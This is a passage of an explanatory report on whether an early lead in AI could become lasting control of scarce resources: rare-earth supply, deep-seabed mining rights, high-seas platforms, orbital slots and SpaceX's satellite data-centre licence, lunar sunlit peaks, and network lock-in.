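The US government has become an investor in mining. A law passed in July 2025 provided $2 billion for stockpiles and $5 billion for investment in mineral supply chains. The Department of War took stakes in mining companies and lent $150 million for a heavy rare-earth refinery at Mountain Pass. It also joined a South Korean company in a planned $7.4 billion smelter in Tennessee that could recover gallium and germanium as well as other metals. MP Materials planned to start commissioning the Mountain Pass refinery in mid-2026, according to S&P Global.

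Washington also made agreements abroad, including a joint investment fund with Ukraine, and another American agency approved a $465 million loan to a rare-earth mine in Brazil. In 2026 rare earths were on the agenda of the G7 group of rich democracies, and ministers from the IEA's member countries gave it a mandate to work on mineral security. Governments of advanced economies committed about $65 billion to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times the 2023 amount, but they have paid out much less.

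A single new plant can quickly change a small market. The US government is investing $150 million in a Louisiana refinery that is meant to recover 50 tons of gallium a year, according to AlCircle's *US gallium strategy*. American manufacturers reported using about 19 tons in 2025. But the economist Ian Lange warns in the same article that oversupply could crash such a small market, leaving the new producers dependent on government support.

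Building a supply of magnets outside China will take longer. The IEA expects that by 2035, existing and announced projects outside China will meet about half of the rest of the world's demand for mined material, a quarter of its demand for refined material and less than a fifth of its demand for magnets. It estimates that a diversified supply chain would cost about $60 billion over ten years. Anthropic alone has committed 15 times as much to computing and infrastructure, so governments and companies could afford it if they were willing to keep paying more than the Chinese price.

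### Dominance in the market, leverage for some years

China still dominates rare-earth refining more than fifteen years after the 2010 dispute made the danger of relying on it clear, largely because it has kept selling. When supplies are cheap, each manufacturer saves money by buying from China and leaves someone else to pay for an alternative. A long and complete embargo would force manufacturers to look elsewhere, so using China's full power over supply would also give others a reason to end its dominance.

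The power to cut off rivals therefore looks temporary, but for heavy rare earths and magnets it could last five to fifteen years, much longer than current leads in AI. A country that could not get magnets might fall badly behind in building robots even if it had the best AI models in the world.

AI could shorten the wait. The IEA notes that venture capital is increasingly going to AI tools for finding and extracting minerals. Better exploration would help little with rare earths, because companies already know of more deposits than they can refine. AI would help more if it found cheaper ways to separate the metals or designed good magnets that don't need rare earths. Companies would still have to get permits and build factories. If AI also made the rest of the economy grow much faster, each year of delay would mean more lost output.

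## Can the high seas or the deep seabed be claimed by getting there first?

No company or country can own the high seas or the deep seabed by arriving first, because almost every government has agreed that nobody may own them. An early arrival can still gain valuable rights, such as an exclusive contract to explore for minerals. Davidson's essay for Forethought lists the high seas among the unclaimed resources that a leading country could seize. The United States is now testing part of this idea in the Pacific, where it may soon let a company mine the seabed without international permission.

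### Where national waters end

Most of the law comes from the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which took effect in 1994. Under the Convention, a country's rights shrink with distance from its coast. The distances below are in nautical miles, each about 1.85 kilometres.

| Zone | Distance from the coast | What the coastal country controls |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea | Up to 12 miles | Almost everything, though foreign ships may pass through |
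| Exclusive economic zone | Up to 200 miles | Fish, minerals, energy and the building of platforms |
| Extended continental shelf | Beyond 200 miles, usually to 350 at most | Resources of the seabed, but not of the water above |
| High seas | Water beyond every economic zone | Nothing |
| The "Area" | Seabed beyond every country's shelf | Nothing |

No country may claim sovereignty over any part of the high seas. Any country may sail, fish, lay cables, build platforms and do research there, as long as it respects other countries' right to do the same. A crew that catches a tuna owns the fish but gains no right to the water.

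The rules for the seabed are stricter. The Convention makes the Area and its minerals the "common heritage of humankind". No state can claim sovereignty over them, and states must share the economic benefits fairly, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) explains. A company that wants to mine there, unlike one that fishes the high seas, therefore needs a contract from the International Seabed Authority, the body in Jamaica through which the Convention's members control mining in the Area.

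### What a contract from the Authority gives its holder

Mining companies are mainly interested in polymetallic nodules, lumps on the seabed that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Many of the nodules lie in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico.

A company needs a member state to sponsor it before it can explore there. An exploration contract lasts 15 years, and the Authority can extend it by five years at a time. During the contract, nobody else may explore the same site for the same kind of mineral, and the holder has priority if it later applies to mine there. The holder never owns the seabed, and it owns minerals only once it has lawfully mined them.

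By July 2026 the Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). None of the holders can start mining, because the Authority's council has not finished the mining rules, as Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports. Many contractors have spent much less than they planned and blame the missing rules.

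An early contract is therefore a fairly cheap way to keep rivals off a site while waiting to see whether mining will pay. But contractors for some minerals have to hand back part of their area as they explore. In July 2026, the council noted that South Korea had given up a third of one site and a German institute three quarters of another.

### How the treaty dealt with early movers

Several countries and companies had spent heavily searching for nodules before diplomats finished the Convention. If the Convention had ignored this work, they would have had a strong reason to stay out. The conference therefore passed a resolution in 1982 to protect "pioneer investors". France, India, Japan, the Soviet Union and four mainly Western groups of companies could qualify if they had spent at least $30 million by the start of 1983. Developing countries had two more years to spend that amount. A registered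 pioneer got the exclusive right to explore up to 150,000 square kilometres, an area larger than England, but had to give back half of it within about eight years.

Seven pioneers, mostly state bodies, eventually registered, and they signed the Authority's first exploration contracts starting in 2001. None has yet mined commercially, so their early start has brought them good sites but no income from selling metal.

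The Convention also made early movers share what they found. An applicant had to offer an area big enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority chose one part to reserve for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own planned mining company, and the applicant got the other. An applicant that split a $10 billion deposit into parts worth $6 billion and $4 billion risked getting the smaller one, so it did best to divide the deposit evenly. The applicant also had to hand over its survey data for both parts, so followers got a site that someone else had paid to explore.

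A company from a rich country can still use the reserved areas by working through a developing one. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has two subsidiaries with contracts for reserved areas, one sponsored by Nauru and the other by Tonga. The company followed the pioneers, benefited from their surveys, and now hopes to mine before any of them.

### The American route

The United States has never joined the Convention. In 1980 Congress passed the *Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act* as a temporary measure until the country joined a treaty. Congress treated seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. UNCLOS Debate, a website about whether the United States should join the Convention, quotes a standard American legal reference work that also compares the minerals to fish, "open to anyone to take".

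Under the Act, the United States claims no sovereignty over the seabed, but a company with a permit may own and sell the minerals it recovers. The permit is exclusive only against Americans and citizens of "reciprocating states", countries the United States has designated because they respect its licences. If a Chinese ship tried to collect the same nodules, the permit would give the American company no right to keep it away, and the Act provides only peaceful ways to settle the dispute.

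Among American companies, the first to file a substantially complete application gets priority. Deep Sea Minerals Corp. said in June 2026 that it had reached that stage (Schuler, 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*). The Act also makes hoarding difficult by limiting a company's mining area to what it needs for 20 years of production.

Starting early under this law has brought little advantage so far. Lockheed Martin still holds two exploration licences from 1984, according to *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining*, a web page by NOAA, which issues the licences. No company held a commercial mining permit when NOAA updated the page in July 2026.

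That may soon change. In *Executive Order 14285* (2025), President Trump told officials to speed up licences for mining beyond national waters, partly to counter China's growing influence over seabed minerals. NOAA then changed its rules so that a company could apply to explore and to mine at the same time, and The Metals Company applied for both in March 2026. In August, NOAA announced in *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) that the application contained everything required, and opened it to public comment for 60 days. On 9 November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

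Two conservation groups also sued NOAA on 30 September for certifying the company's exploration application, an earlier step in the process. They say the agency withheld documents the public had a right to see, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

### Why other states object

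At the Authority's meetings in July 2026, members reaffirmed that it alone may regulate mining in the Area. France and Spain said that any mining outside its control would be outside international law. China, Russia and the African states complained that applications made outside the Convention overlapped with about 80,000 square kilometres of the reserved areas. American officials replied that they had only announced applications, not approved any. By then 46 countries wanted a moratorium or pause on all deep-sea mining.

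The legal dispute is about whether the common-heritage rule binds a country that never joined the treaty. Defenders of the rule argue that it has become customary law, which binds countries even without a treaty. They can point out that the United States voted for the principle at the United Nations in 1970. Congress acknowledged that vote in the 1980 Act but said that a future treaty was supposed to define the principle.

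Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag* that the United States has a duty to prevent pollution and assess environmental harm, regardless of who has the right to the minerals. Mining stirs up plumes of sediment, which can drift beyond the licensed area. One company's mine could therefore damage a neighbouring site that the Authority has assigned to someone else.

Uncertain ownership could also make the metal harder to sell. The Convention's members may not recognise rights to minerals that a company takes from the Area outside the treaty's rules, so a smelter in Japan or South Korea might hesitate to buy American-licensed nodules. The 1980 Act generally requires companies to process nodules in the United States, which would avoid this problem if the country had enough suitable plants. Even then, nodules would do little to ease the magnet shortage, because they are mainly a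 source of other metals.

The Authority has some power over The Metals Company because the company still wants the Authority's contracts. In 2025 the council called for an inquiry into contractors that might be breaking their obligations. The company's Nauru subsidiary sued. In July 2026 a court ordered the Authority to follow due process but did not suspend the inquiry, according to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026). Two days later the council extended the subsidiary's exploration contract, though several members said the extension did not prejudge the inquiry.

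The Metals Company can therefore use the Authority's rules to keep other contractors off its sites while it asks the US government for permission to mine. Greenpeace told the council that the American application also used data the subsidiary had collected under its contract. If that strategy succeeds, other contractors will have less reason to wait for the Authority's mining rules.

### What became of the guano islands

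The United States has turned early arrival into ownership before. In the 1850s farmers wanted guano, dried bird droppings that make an excellent fertiliser, and Peru controlled the best supply. The Guano Islands Act of 1856 let an American who found guano on an island take peaceful possession of it, provided no other government controlled the island and no other country's citizens occupied it. The president could then treat the island as belonging to the United States and defend it with the navy. The discoverer got the exclusive right to sell the guano, at a capped price.

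Americans claimed about a hundred islands in this way, and the United States still claims about ten. Many claims lapsed when the guano ran out or turned out not to exist, and the Act did not oblige the United States to keep an island after that. The United States dropped other claims in favour of neighbours with a better one. It recognised Honduras's ownership of the Swan Islands in the early 1970s, and it gave up claims to 14 Pacific islands in a treaty with Kiribati that took effect in 1983. Haiti still disputes the American claim to Navassa.

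The claims that lasted usually needed more than discovery. In 1935 the United States began sending small groups of young men, most of them Hawaiian, to live on Howland, Baker and Jarvis islands, because it wanted landing places for aircraft and worried about a British claim. The islands later gained a value that nobody had foreseen in 1856. When countries began to claim 200-mile economic zones, one isolated island could come with rights over as much as 430,000 square kilometres of sea. (Under the Convention, a rock that cannot support human habitation or economic life gets no such zone, so some of these claims are open to challenge.)

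This is a useful precedent for a leader that hopes to hold a resource until it finds a better use for it, but it applies poorly to the high seas. In 1856 the law allowed countries to acquire unowned land. Today no country can acquire the open ocean in the same way, and the Convention gives artificial islands no territorial sea or economic zone of their own.

### What a floating data centre could secure

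An AI company might want to put data centres at sea to cool them with seawater and avoid waiting for a connection to the electricity grid. Google patented a floating data centre in 2009, and from 2018 to 2020 Microsoft tested 864 servers in a sealed container on the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands. A data centre near the coast is easier to connect to power and data cables, but it is also under the control of the coastal country.

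On the high seas, a ship is mainly subject to the law of its flag state, the country that registered it. A company could choose a flag with light rules, but governments on land could still reach its owners, staff and bank accounts. American export controls on advanced chips would still apply. If the ship had no flag, any country's navy could board it to check its nationality.

Sealand, a wartime fort off the English coast, shows how little an offshore platform protects its occupants. Roy Bates occupied it in 1967 and declared it a country. The fort was then just outside British territorial waters, and in 1968 an English court decided that it had no jurisdiction over a shooting there. Britain extended its territorial waters to 12 miles in 1987, which put Sealand inside them. In 2000 a company called HavenCo started selling data hosting on the fort, promising customers freedom from most governments'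 rules, but it closed within a decade. No country has recognised Sealand as a state.

A platform also controls very little space. In an economic zone, a country can usually keep ships 500 metres away from a platform. If the same distance applied on the high seas, each platform would have less than 0.8 square kilometres to itself, and a hundred of them would cover about the area of a small city. The high seas make up almost two thirds of the ocean, so a rival could anchor somewhere else. A large fleet could crowd others out of a good fishing ground or a convenient spot near a cable, but only while it stayed there.

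An AI leader would therefore gain speed rather than a lasting right to the sea. If floating data centres let it add computing power two years before its rivals could get grid connections, it might extend its lead in AI.

The High Seas Treaty, in force since January 2026, makes even this harder for its members. A member that controls a planned activity on the high seas must examine the risk if the activity may do more than minor or temporary harm, and may then have to carry out a full environmental assessment. Members can also create protected areas there, by a three-quarters vote if they cannot agree unanimously. But the country in charge of a project still decides whether it goes ahead, and members can opt out of a protected area on certain grounds. The treaty leaves seabed mining to the Authority. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it, so most of the treaty's requirements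 would not apply to a data centre under the American flag.

### Could presence harden into a right?

A unilateral claim to the seabed has become law before. In 1945 President Truman declared that the United States controlled the resources of its continental shelf, well beyond its territorial waters. Other coastal countries soon made similar claims, and a 1958 treaty recognised such rights for all of them. Truman's claim succeeded because other governments copied it. Every coastal country could gain from the same rule, so few had a reason to object.

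Most countries would not benefit similarly from mining the Area. Few have companies that could do it, and the rest would lose their share of the common heritage. China is able to mine and is a rival of the United States, but it sponsors more of the Authority's exploration contracts than any other country, so it has much to lose if the system collapses. Objections like those of July 2026 also matter legally, because new customary law depends on states accepting a practice as lawful, and silence can count as acceptance.

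A powerful state can occupy part of the sea without a recognised right to it. China has built artificial islands with runways on disputed reefs in the South China Sea. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected its claim to historic rights over the sea's resources and found that its construction on one reef had violated the Philippines' rights. China ignored the ruling and still occupies the reefs. Occupying them has given it practical control for more than a decade, but it has to keep paying for ships and garrisons, and other countries still send warships through the waters it claims.

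American seabed permits would become secure rights only if other countries capable of mining recognised them. The 1980 Act provides for this through arrangements with reciprocating states, but the countries that made them with the United States in the 1980s, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, have since joined the Convention. To recognise the permits now, they would have to break its rules, leave it or persuade other members to change it. The study of international benefit-sharing that Trump ordered in 2025 could help win over some governments.

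Each of those governments would want something in return, most likely recognition of its own companies' sites. The United States could then gain secure rights to a few good sites, but only by accepting its rivals' equally secure rights to others.

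## Does being first in orbit or on the Moon bring lasting rights?

A country or company that reaches an orbit or a place on the Moon first does not own it, because the main spacefaring countries have agreed not to claim territory beyond Earth. However, American law lets a company keep the minerals it mines in space, and an operator that files early for radio frequencies usually gets priority over those that file later. The first to arrive on the Moon might also be able to keep others away from a few valuable sites.

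### Why space could make a lead permanent

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson estimates that a country able to collect all of the Sun's energy could raise its output about a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials. He suggests that a country might use a temporary lead in technology, wealth or military power to take the solar system's resources before anyone else could.

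The more modest of Davidson's two claims is that a country could preserve its existing share of world output by taking space resources. Suppose that AI gives the United States 90% of world output. Its growth will slow as it nears the limits of what technology can do, and other countries will then catch up. But if it takes 90% of the solar system's resources while it is still ahead, other countries will have only the remaining 10% to use, even if they copy all its technology.

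The bolder claim is that a country could enlarge its share. A country with 60% of world output would presumably build about 60% of the rockets and take about 60% of the new resources. To take 90%, it would need a winner-takes-all dynamic, in which a small head start brings a much larger share. Davidson finds such a dynamic plausible but leaves open whether it exists.

Machines that build copies of themselves could create one. Suppose that two countries have solar collectors in space that double in number every year, and that one country started three years earlier. It will always have eight times as many collectors as its rival. If both continue until no sunlight is left, it will end up with eight ninths of the total, or 89%. With a head start of T years and a doubling time of d years, the leader's final share is:

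2^(T/d) / (1 + 2^(T/d))

If the collectors double every six months, the same three-year head start gives the leader more than 98%. This assumes that the follower never learns to build collectors faster than the leader did and does not interfere.

Other countries might well interfere. Davidson notes that they may refuse to let one country take everything if doing so would make it strong enough to dominate them, unless it could convincingly promise to respect their sovereignty. He leaves military intervention out of his analysis.

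### What the law allows

More than 110 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article II bars countries from acquiring any part of space "by claim of sovereignty, by means of use or occupation", or in any other way. Building a base in a crater therefore does not make a country the crater's owner, whereas Americans in the 1850s could gain a guano island by occupying it. A country still keeps control of its own spacecraft, so a rival may not remove a satellite just because nobody owns its orbit.

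Companies cannot easily escape this ban. Each government must authorise and supervise what its companies do in space, and is responsible to other countries for their actions. A company that claimed a piece of the Moon would need a government to recognise its title, and most lawyers think recognition would break the treaty.

The Outer Space Treaty has no specific rule about mining. In 2015 the United States passed a law that entitles Americans to own and sell what they extract from the Moon or an asteroid, but disclaims sovereignty over either. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. The reasoning is the same as for the high seas, where fishers can own their catch without owning the sea. It works less well for a small deposit of ice, because one company could extract and keep all of it.

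No authority issues contracts for resources in space, as one does for the deep seabed. A 1979 agreement would have made the Moon's resources a common heritage and led to international rules for mining them, but fewer than 20 countries have joined, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

The United States has instead gathered support for its own view through the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon. Eight countries signed them on the first day, in October 2020, and more than 50 have now done so. Signatories accept that mining is not in itself a claim to territory. Many have no means of reaching the Moon, but signing requires little of them and may bring work with NASA.

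The Accords also provide for safety zones, areas around a site where one operator's normal work, or an accident, could harm another's. The operator announces the zone's size and the reason for it, and other signatories consult the operator before entering. A zone should be no larger than the work requires, end when the work ends and leave the Moon open to everyone. But no treaty sets a maximum size, and the operator makes the first judgement about how much room it needs. China and Russia have not signed the Accords, so they owe an American site only the "due regard" for other countries' interests that the 1967 treaty requires of every member.

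### How governments reserve orbits on paper

A satellite that communicates by radio needs frequencies on which nearby satellites will not drown it out. Governments register these frequencies and the satellites' orbits with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. In most cases the earlier filing has priority, so a later operator must avoid interfering with the earlier system or reach an agreement with its owner. Priority applies to the radio signals and gives no right to the orbit itself.

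An early filing is most valuable in geostationary orbit, about 35,800 kilometres above the equator. A satellite there circles the Earth once a day, so it seems to stand still and a television dish can point at it permanently. If two satellites using the same frequencies are too close together, their signals interfere, which limits the number of good positions. In 1976 several equatorial countries claimed ownership of the parts of this orbit above their territory, but other countries did not accept the claim.

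Filing for an orbital position cost little and did not require a satellite, so governments began to reserve places for "paper satellites" that nobody was building. In the late 1980s Tonga, which had no satellites, applied for 16 positions. After other operators objected, it kept about half a dozen and leased some of them out. The practice later spread to low orbits, and in 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites.

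The ITU's members responded with deadlines. A filing now lapses unless a satellite starts using the frequencies within seven years. Since 2019, operators of large constellations (fleets of satellites that work together) in the main commercial frequency bands have also had to launch 10% of their satellites within nine years of filing, half within 12 and all within 14. An operator that misses one of these launch deadlines has to cut its filing back towards the number it has launched.

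Members also agreed a plan in 1988 that guarantees each country a position in geostationary orbit for certain frequencies, even if it cannot yet afford a satellite. No places are reserved in low orbits. Deadlines there remove applicants that never meant to launch, but they do not restrain a leader that can launch everything it files for.

### SpaceX's million satellites

SpaceX has the largest such plan. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, allowed it to launch up to one million data-centre satellites, in a system called Starmind. The satellites would run AI on nearly constant sunlight, which would let SpaceX avoid the power shortages that delay data centres on the ground.

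When the FCC invited comments in February, it noted that SpaceX had called the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses all of its star's energy. Each satellite will be 70 to 75 metres in size, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. Even if each were a square of solar panels 75 metres wide, a million of them would catch only about one fifty-trillionth of the Sun's output.

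SpaceX's approved orbits are between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up, and its satellites will communicate mainly by laser. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that SpaceX may use two radio frequency ranges, but only for backup and emergency control. SpaceX cannot claim protection from other operators' signals, and it must stop transmitting at once if it causes documented harmful interference. The licence therefore gives SpaceX little power to shut rivals out through radio priority.

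Smith (2026) explains in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* that the FCC sets deadlines to stop operators from holding unused frequencies that others want.

| Deadline | Satellites required |
|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 |
| 25 November 2040 | The rest |

These deadlines come 7, 9, 12 and 14 years after the approval, the same intervals as in the ITU's rules. The FCC's traditional deadlines were stricter, at six years for half a constellation and nine for all of it. SpaceX had asked for an exemption from the deadlines and from the bond that an operator forfeits if it misses them.

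If SpaceX only just met the 2038 deadline, it would then have to launch about 680 satellites a day for two years to finish on time. In November 2026, after seven years of launching its Starlink internet satellites, it had about 11,000 in orbit. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* reports that the authorisation does not specify whether SpaceX has to launch all one million. The FCC usually penalises a missed deadline by reducing the licence to the satellites already in orbit, so SpaceX could launch only 50,000 of the million it asked for and still keep its licence for those.

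### Who objected, and why

Amazon Leo (2026), Amazon's satellite internet business, made the most direct accusation of pre-emption. In its petition against SpaceX's plan, it said the application might be "an attempt to stake a priority claim" to a large part of low orbit without any real intention of filling it. It argued that launching a million satellites would take centuries even with all the world's launch capacity. It also noted that SpaceX had not yet made the ITU filing it would need for international priority. That omission weakens the accusation a little, because a company that mainly wanted priority would have good reason to file early.

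Amazon had to launch half of its 3,232 satellites by 30 July 2026, but it had only 212 in orbit that March and had asked the FCC for a waiver, according to Via Satellite (2026). Strict enforcement would have hurt Amazon, a follower, rather than the leader. Deadlines meant to prevent hoarding can therefore help the company with the most rockets, because it can meet them most easily.

Viasat, another satellite operator, complained of interference and congestion. Broadband Breakfast's *Satellite Operators Opposed to SpaceX’s Planned Direct-to-Cell Constellation* (2026) reports that Viasat had already opposed a separate SpaceX plan for 15,000 satellites, arguing that it would give SpaceX "greater ability and incentive to foreclose other operators". Ground-based wireless internet providers feared interference with their own links.

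Other objections concerned astronomy and the environment. The American Astronomical Society said the satellites would harm both telescopes and the public's view of the night sky. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, wanted the FCC to examine the effects of so many launches and so many satellites burning up in the atmosphere. Earthjustice's *Coalition Calls for Rigorous Federal Review of Space-Based Data Center Proposals* describes a petition to stop all such licences until the FCC reviewed the environmental risks. The FCC ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. It put off deciding whether SpaceX could dispose of some satellites by means other than burning them up.

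### How much of low orbit would they fill?

About 16,000 satellites were in orbit in March 2026, and SpaceX ran some 10,000 of them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Not Receptive to Amazon’s Petition to Deny SpaceX Application*. A million more would multiply the total about sixtyfold, but SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) puts the space they would occupy at only 0.005% of the volume between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 kilometres.

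To get this figure, SpaceX imagined a tube one kilometre wide around each of the 1,544 orbits in an example layout. Each tube has a volume of about 35,500 cubic kilometres, so together they fill about 55 million of the region's 1.1 trillion cubic kilometres. The approved orbits lie in the lower part of the region, which has less than a third of the volume, so the tubes would fill about 0.017% of that part.

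Volume is a poor guide to crowding, however, because satellites in low orbit travel at more than seven kilometres a second and have to stay well clear of one another. In the same layout, half of the satellites follow just 44 orbits that pass near the poles and stay in almost constant sunlight. Each of these orbits holds more than 11,000 satellites, or one every four kilometres, so a satellite would pass any given point about every half second.

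A rival could put its own rings of satellites at other altitudes, and SpaceX says there is room for several systems of the same size. But any spacecraft heading for a higher orbit would have to pass through SpaceX's rings. Amazon Leo expects that avoiding collisions would take almost continuous manoeuvres, with other operators bearing much of the cost. SpaceX replies that it updates its satellites' predicted positions about once an hour and has moved satellites out of the way of Amazon's launches.

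Dead satellites could close an orbit more effectively than working ones. If 99% of a million satellites were disposed of safely, the other 10,000 would be left drifting. SpaceX says it has only one inactive satellite in orbit today, but the new satellites will be much larger and differently designed. At altitudes near 1,000 kilometres, the air is so thin that wreckage can stay up for centuries. Wreckage would endanger SpaceX's satellites as well as its rivals', so the company has a strong interest in preventing it.

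SpaceX would also have to keep replacing its satellites to hold its place. If they last about five years, the planned life of a Starlink satellite, a full constellation would need 200,000 new ones every year. If SpaceX lost its advantage in cheap launches, it would struggle to keep this up, and followers could move into the orbits it left. The constellation would therefore depend on SpaceX's lead in rockets and could do little to prolong it.

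### Does an American licence bind anyone else?

Blue Origin, the rocket company founded by Amazon's Jeff Bezos, asked the FCC to state in SpaceX's licence that the licence gave no right to particular orbits. SpaceX called this a truism and said it had never claimed exclusive access or priority over future systems. It also accused Amazon of spending years asking the FCC to keep other companies away from the altitudes Amazon wanted.

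The FCC can require other American operators, and foreign ones that serve American customers, to plan around SpaceX's satellites, but it has no authority over a Chinese constellation that serves China. The space lawyer Gregory Radisic told Newsweek that the United States remains responsible for SpaceX's activities under the Outer Space Treaty and must have due regard for other countries' interests. He thinks decisions with global effects need international coordination and perhaps new rules, not just domestic licences.

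No international body assigns orbital altitudes, so an operator that fills an orbit first gains some practical control over it. A later operator that ignored the satellites already there would put its own at risk. China has a similar kind of control over the reefs it occupies in the South China Sea, but an orbit is easier to replace than a reef. A rival can often get much the same sunlight 50 kilometres higher or lower.

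### The sunlit peaks of the Moon

Real scarcity is easier to find on the Moon. Most places have two weeks of daylight followed by two weeks of night, which makes solar power difficult. But the Moon's axis is almost upright, so near the poles the Sun circles close to the horizon, and a few high ridges and crater rims stay lit for most of the year. Nearby craters never get sunlight and probably contain ice, which a base could turn into drinking water, oxygen and rocket fuel.

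The astronomer Martin Elvis and two colleagues estimated in 2016 that these sunlit peaks together cover about one square kilometre of the Moon's 38 million. They imagined a country putting a simple radio telescope on one of them to study the Sun. Visitors would disturb the measurements, so the country could reasonably ask everyone to stay away. It would then control the peak for as long as the telescope worked, without claiming any territory.

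Safety zones could have the same effect. A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about an eighth of a square kilometre, so eight well-placed zones would cover as much area as all the peaks together. An operator could justify a larger zone, because a landing rocket throws dust and stones a long way. When Apollo 12 landed in 1969, its exhaust sandblasted an older American probe about 160 metres away. In its guidelines for protecting the Apollo sites, NASA asks operators to land other spacecraft at least two kilometres away. A zone with that radius covers more than 12 square kilometres.

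The United States and China are both planning bases near the Moon's south pole, so they may want some of the same ground. They could use different peaks or share one, since solar panels on tall masts can stand close together without blocking much light if their owners coordinate. A base with a nuclear reactor could do without the sunlit peaks, but the reactor would give its owner another reason to keep people away. In August 2025 NASA's acting head, Sean Duffy, ordered the agency to speed up its plans for a lunar reactor, warning that the first country to place one might declare a "keep-out zone".

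The peaks on the Moon offer a stronger first-mover advantage than any orbit, because there are few of them and an early arrival could hold one for decades. They would matter a great deal to lunar industry if it grew large. Until then, a monopoly on them would do almost nothing to extend a lead in AI.

### What followers could do about it

Followers can launch satellites too. In December 2025 Chinese organisations filed with the ITU for about 200,000 satellites. In 2026, according to Newsweek, Chinese state media said the country planned to put AI data centres in space within five years and to have an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030. Smith cites a list of nine companies planning orbital data centres, five of them American. But SpaceX has far more satellites in orbit than any rival, so plans and filings alone do not show that its rivals can keep up.

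A country that fell far behind could threaten to destroy the leader's satellites instead of trying to match them. Satellites follow predictable paths and are hard to hide or armour. In 2007 China shot down one of its own and created more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. An American nuclear test in space in 1962 damaged several satellites, including some far from the explosion. Such an attack would also harm the attacker's own satellites, but a country with few satellites has less to lose than a leader that runs its AI on a million of them.

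Followers could also negotiate for reserved places in low orbit, like those in geostationary orbit, or for a limit on the size of safety zones. The leader has more reason to agree while it still needs their radio frequencies, customers and ground stations. Any member can leave the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice, so the ban on claiming territory may be weakest when one country is far enough ahead to profit from breaking it.

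The size of space also weakens Davidson's argument. His modest claim, that a leader can preserve its share, holds only once the best resources are nearly all taken. Suppose the leader collects a millionth of the Sun's output and a follower collects a tenth as much. The follower can grow a thousandfold, and far overtake the leader, without taking anything the leader uses. To prevent this, the leader would have to defend resources it was not yet using or fill the solar system before followers could expand.

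Filling the solar system would take a long time unless machines in space could copy themselves very quickly. The power they collect would have to double about 45 times to grow from the generous estimate for SpaceX's million satellites to the Sun's whole output. If SpaceX finished its constellation in 2040 and the total then doubled every year, it would reach that level in about 2085. Followers would have decades to copy the leader's machines or challenge its share.

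## How do installed networks and platforms keep users from leaving?

A leader may be able to keep its customers if leaving would mean giving up a network that other people use, rewriting their software, or starting again with a supplier that knows nothing about them. In AI, the difficulty of leaving varies a great deal. Businesses change AI models fairly often but hardly ever change the cloud provider whose computers they rent.

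### How a small early lead can decide a market

The economist Brian Arthur explained how a whole market could end up with one technology by chance in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which developed his earlier working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. In his model, users arrive one at a time in random order, and each permanently chooses technology A or B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but both technologies have increasing returns, so each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. This may happen because makers learn from experience or because users benefit from one another. For example, *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, notes that a track gauge is more useful to a railway if more connecting railways use it.

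Suppose that a people have already chosen A and b people have chosen B, and that each adoption adds one point of value.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| To someone who prefers A | 10 + a | 7 + b |
| To someone who prefers B | 7 + a | 10 + b |

At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead rises and falls like a running count of coin tosses. Once A is four users ahead, even people who prefer B get more from A. If nobody has chosen B, for example, they get at least 11 points from A and 10 from B. Everyone then chooses A, so its lead keeps growing. B would likewise win if it got four users ahead. On average, it takes only 16 arrivals for one side to get that far ahead, and a company that signed up four friends before anyone else arrived would win immediately.

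In general, the market tips when the lead exceeds g/r, where g is the strength of people's preference for their favourite and r is the value each adoption adds. If each adoption added only a tenth of a point, one side would need a lead of 31 adoptions, which would take 961 arrivals on average to build.

A government that wanted to rescue B would have to act early. A subsidy of just over one point per user is enough to win back people who prefer B when A is four ahead, but it takes more than 17 points per user when A is 20 ahead.

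The winner can also be the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, all users have the same taste. Technology A is worth 10 to the first user and gains one point with every ten adoptions, while technology B starts at 4 and gains three. The first user picks A, and so does everyone else. After 100 adoptions, A is worth 20. B would have been worth 34 after as many, but nobody wants to adopt it first and get only 4.

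These results hold only if the benefit of a larger network keeps growing as more people join. If the benefit stopped growing at two points in the first example, people who preferred B would keep choosing it and both technologies would survive. Compatibility has a similar effect. If users of A and B could exchange messages freely, each new user of A would also make B more useful, and A's lead would no longer give it an advantage. A leader therefore has a reason to make its product work badly with its rivals' products.

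### The keyboard dispute

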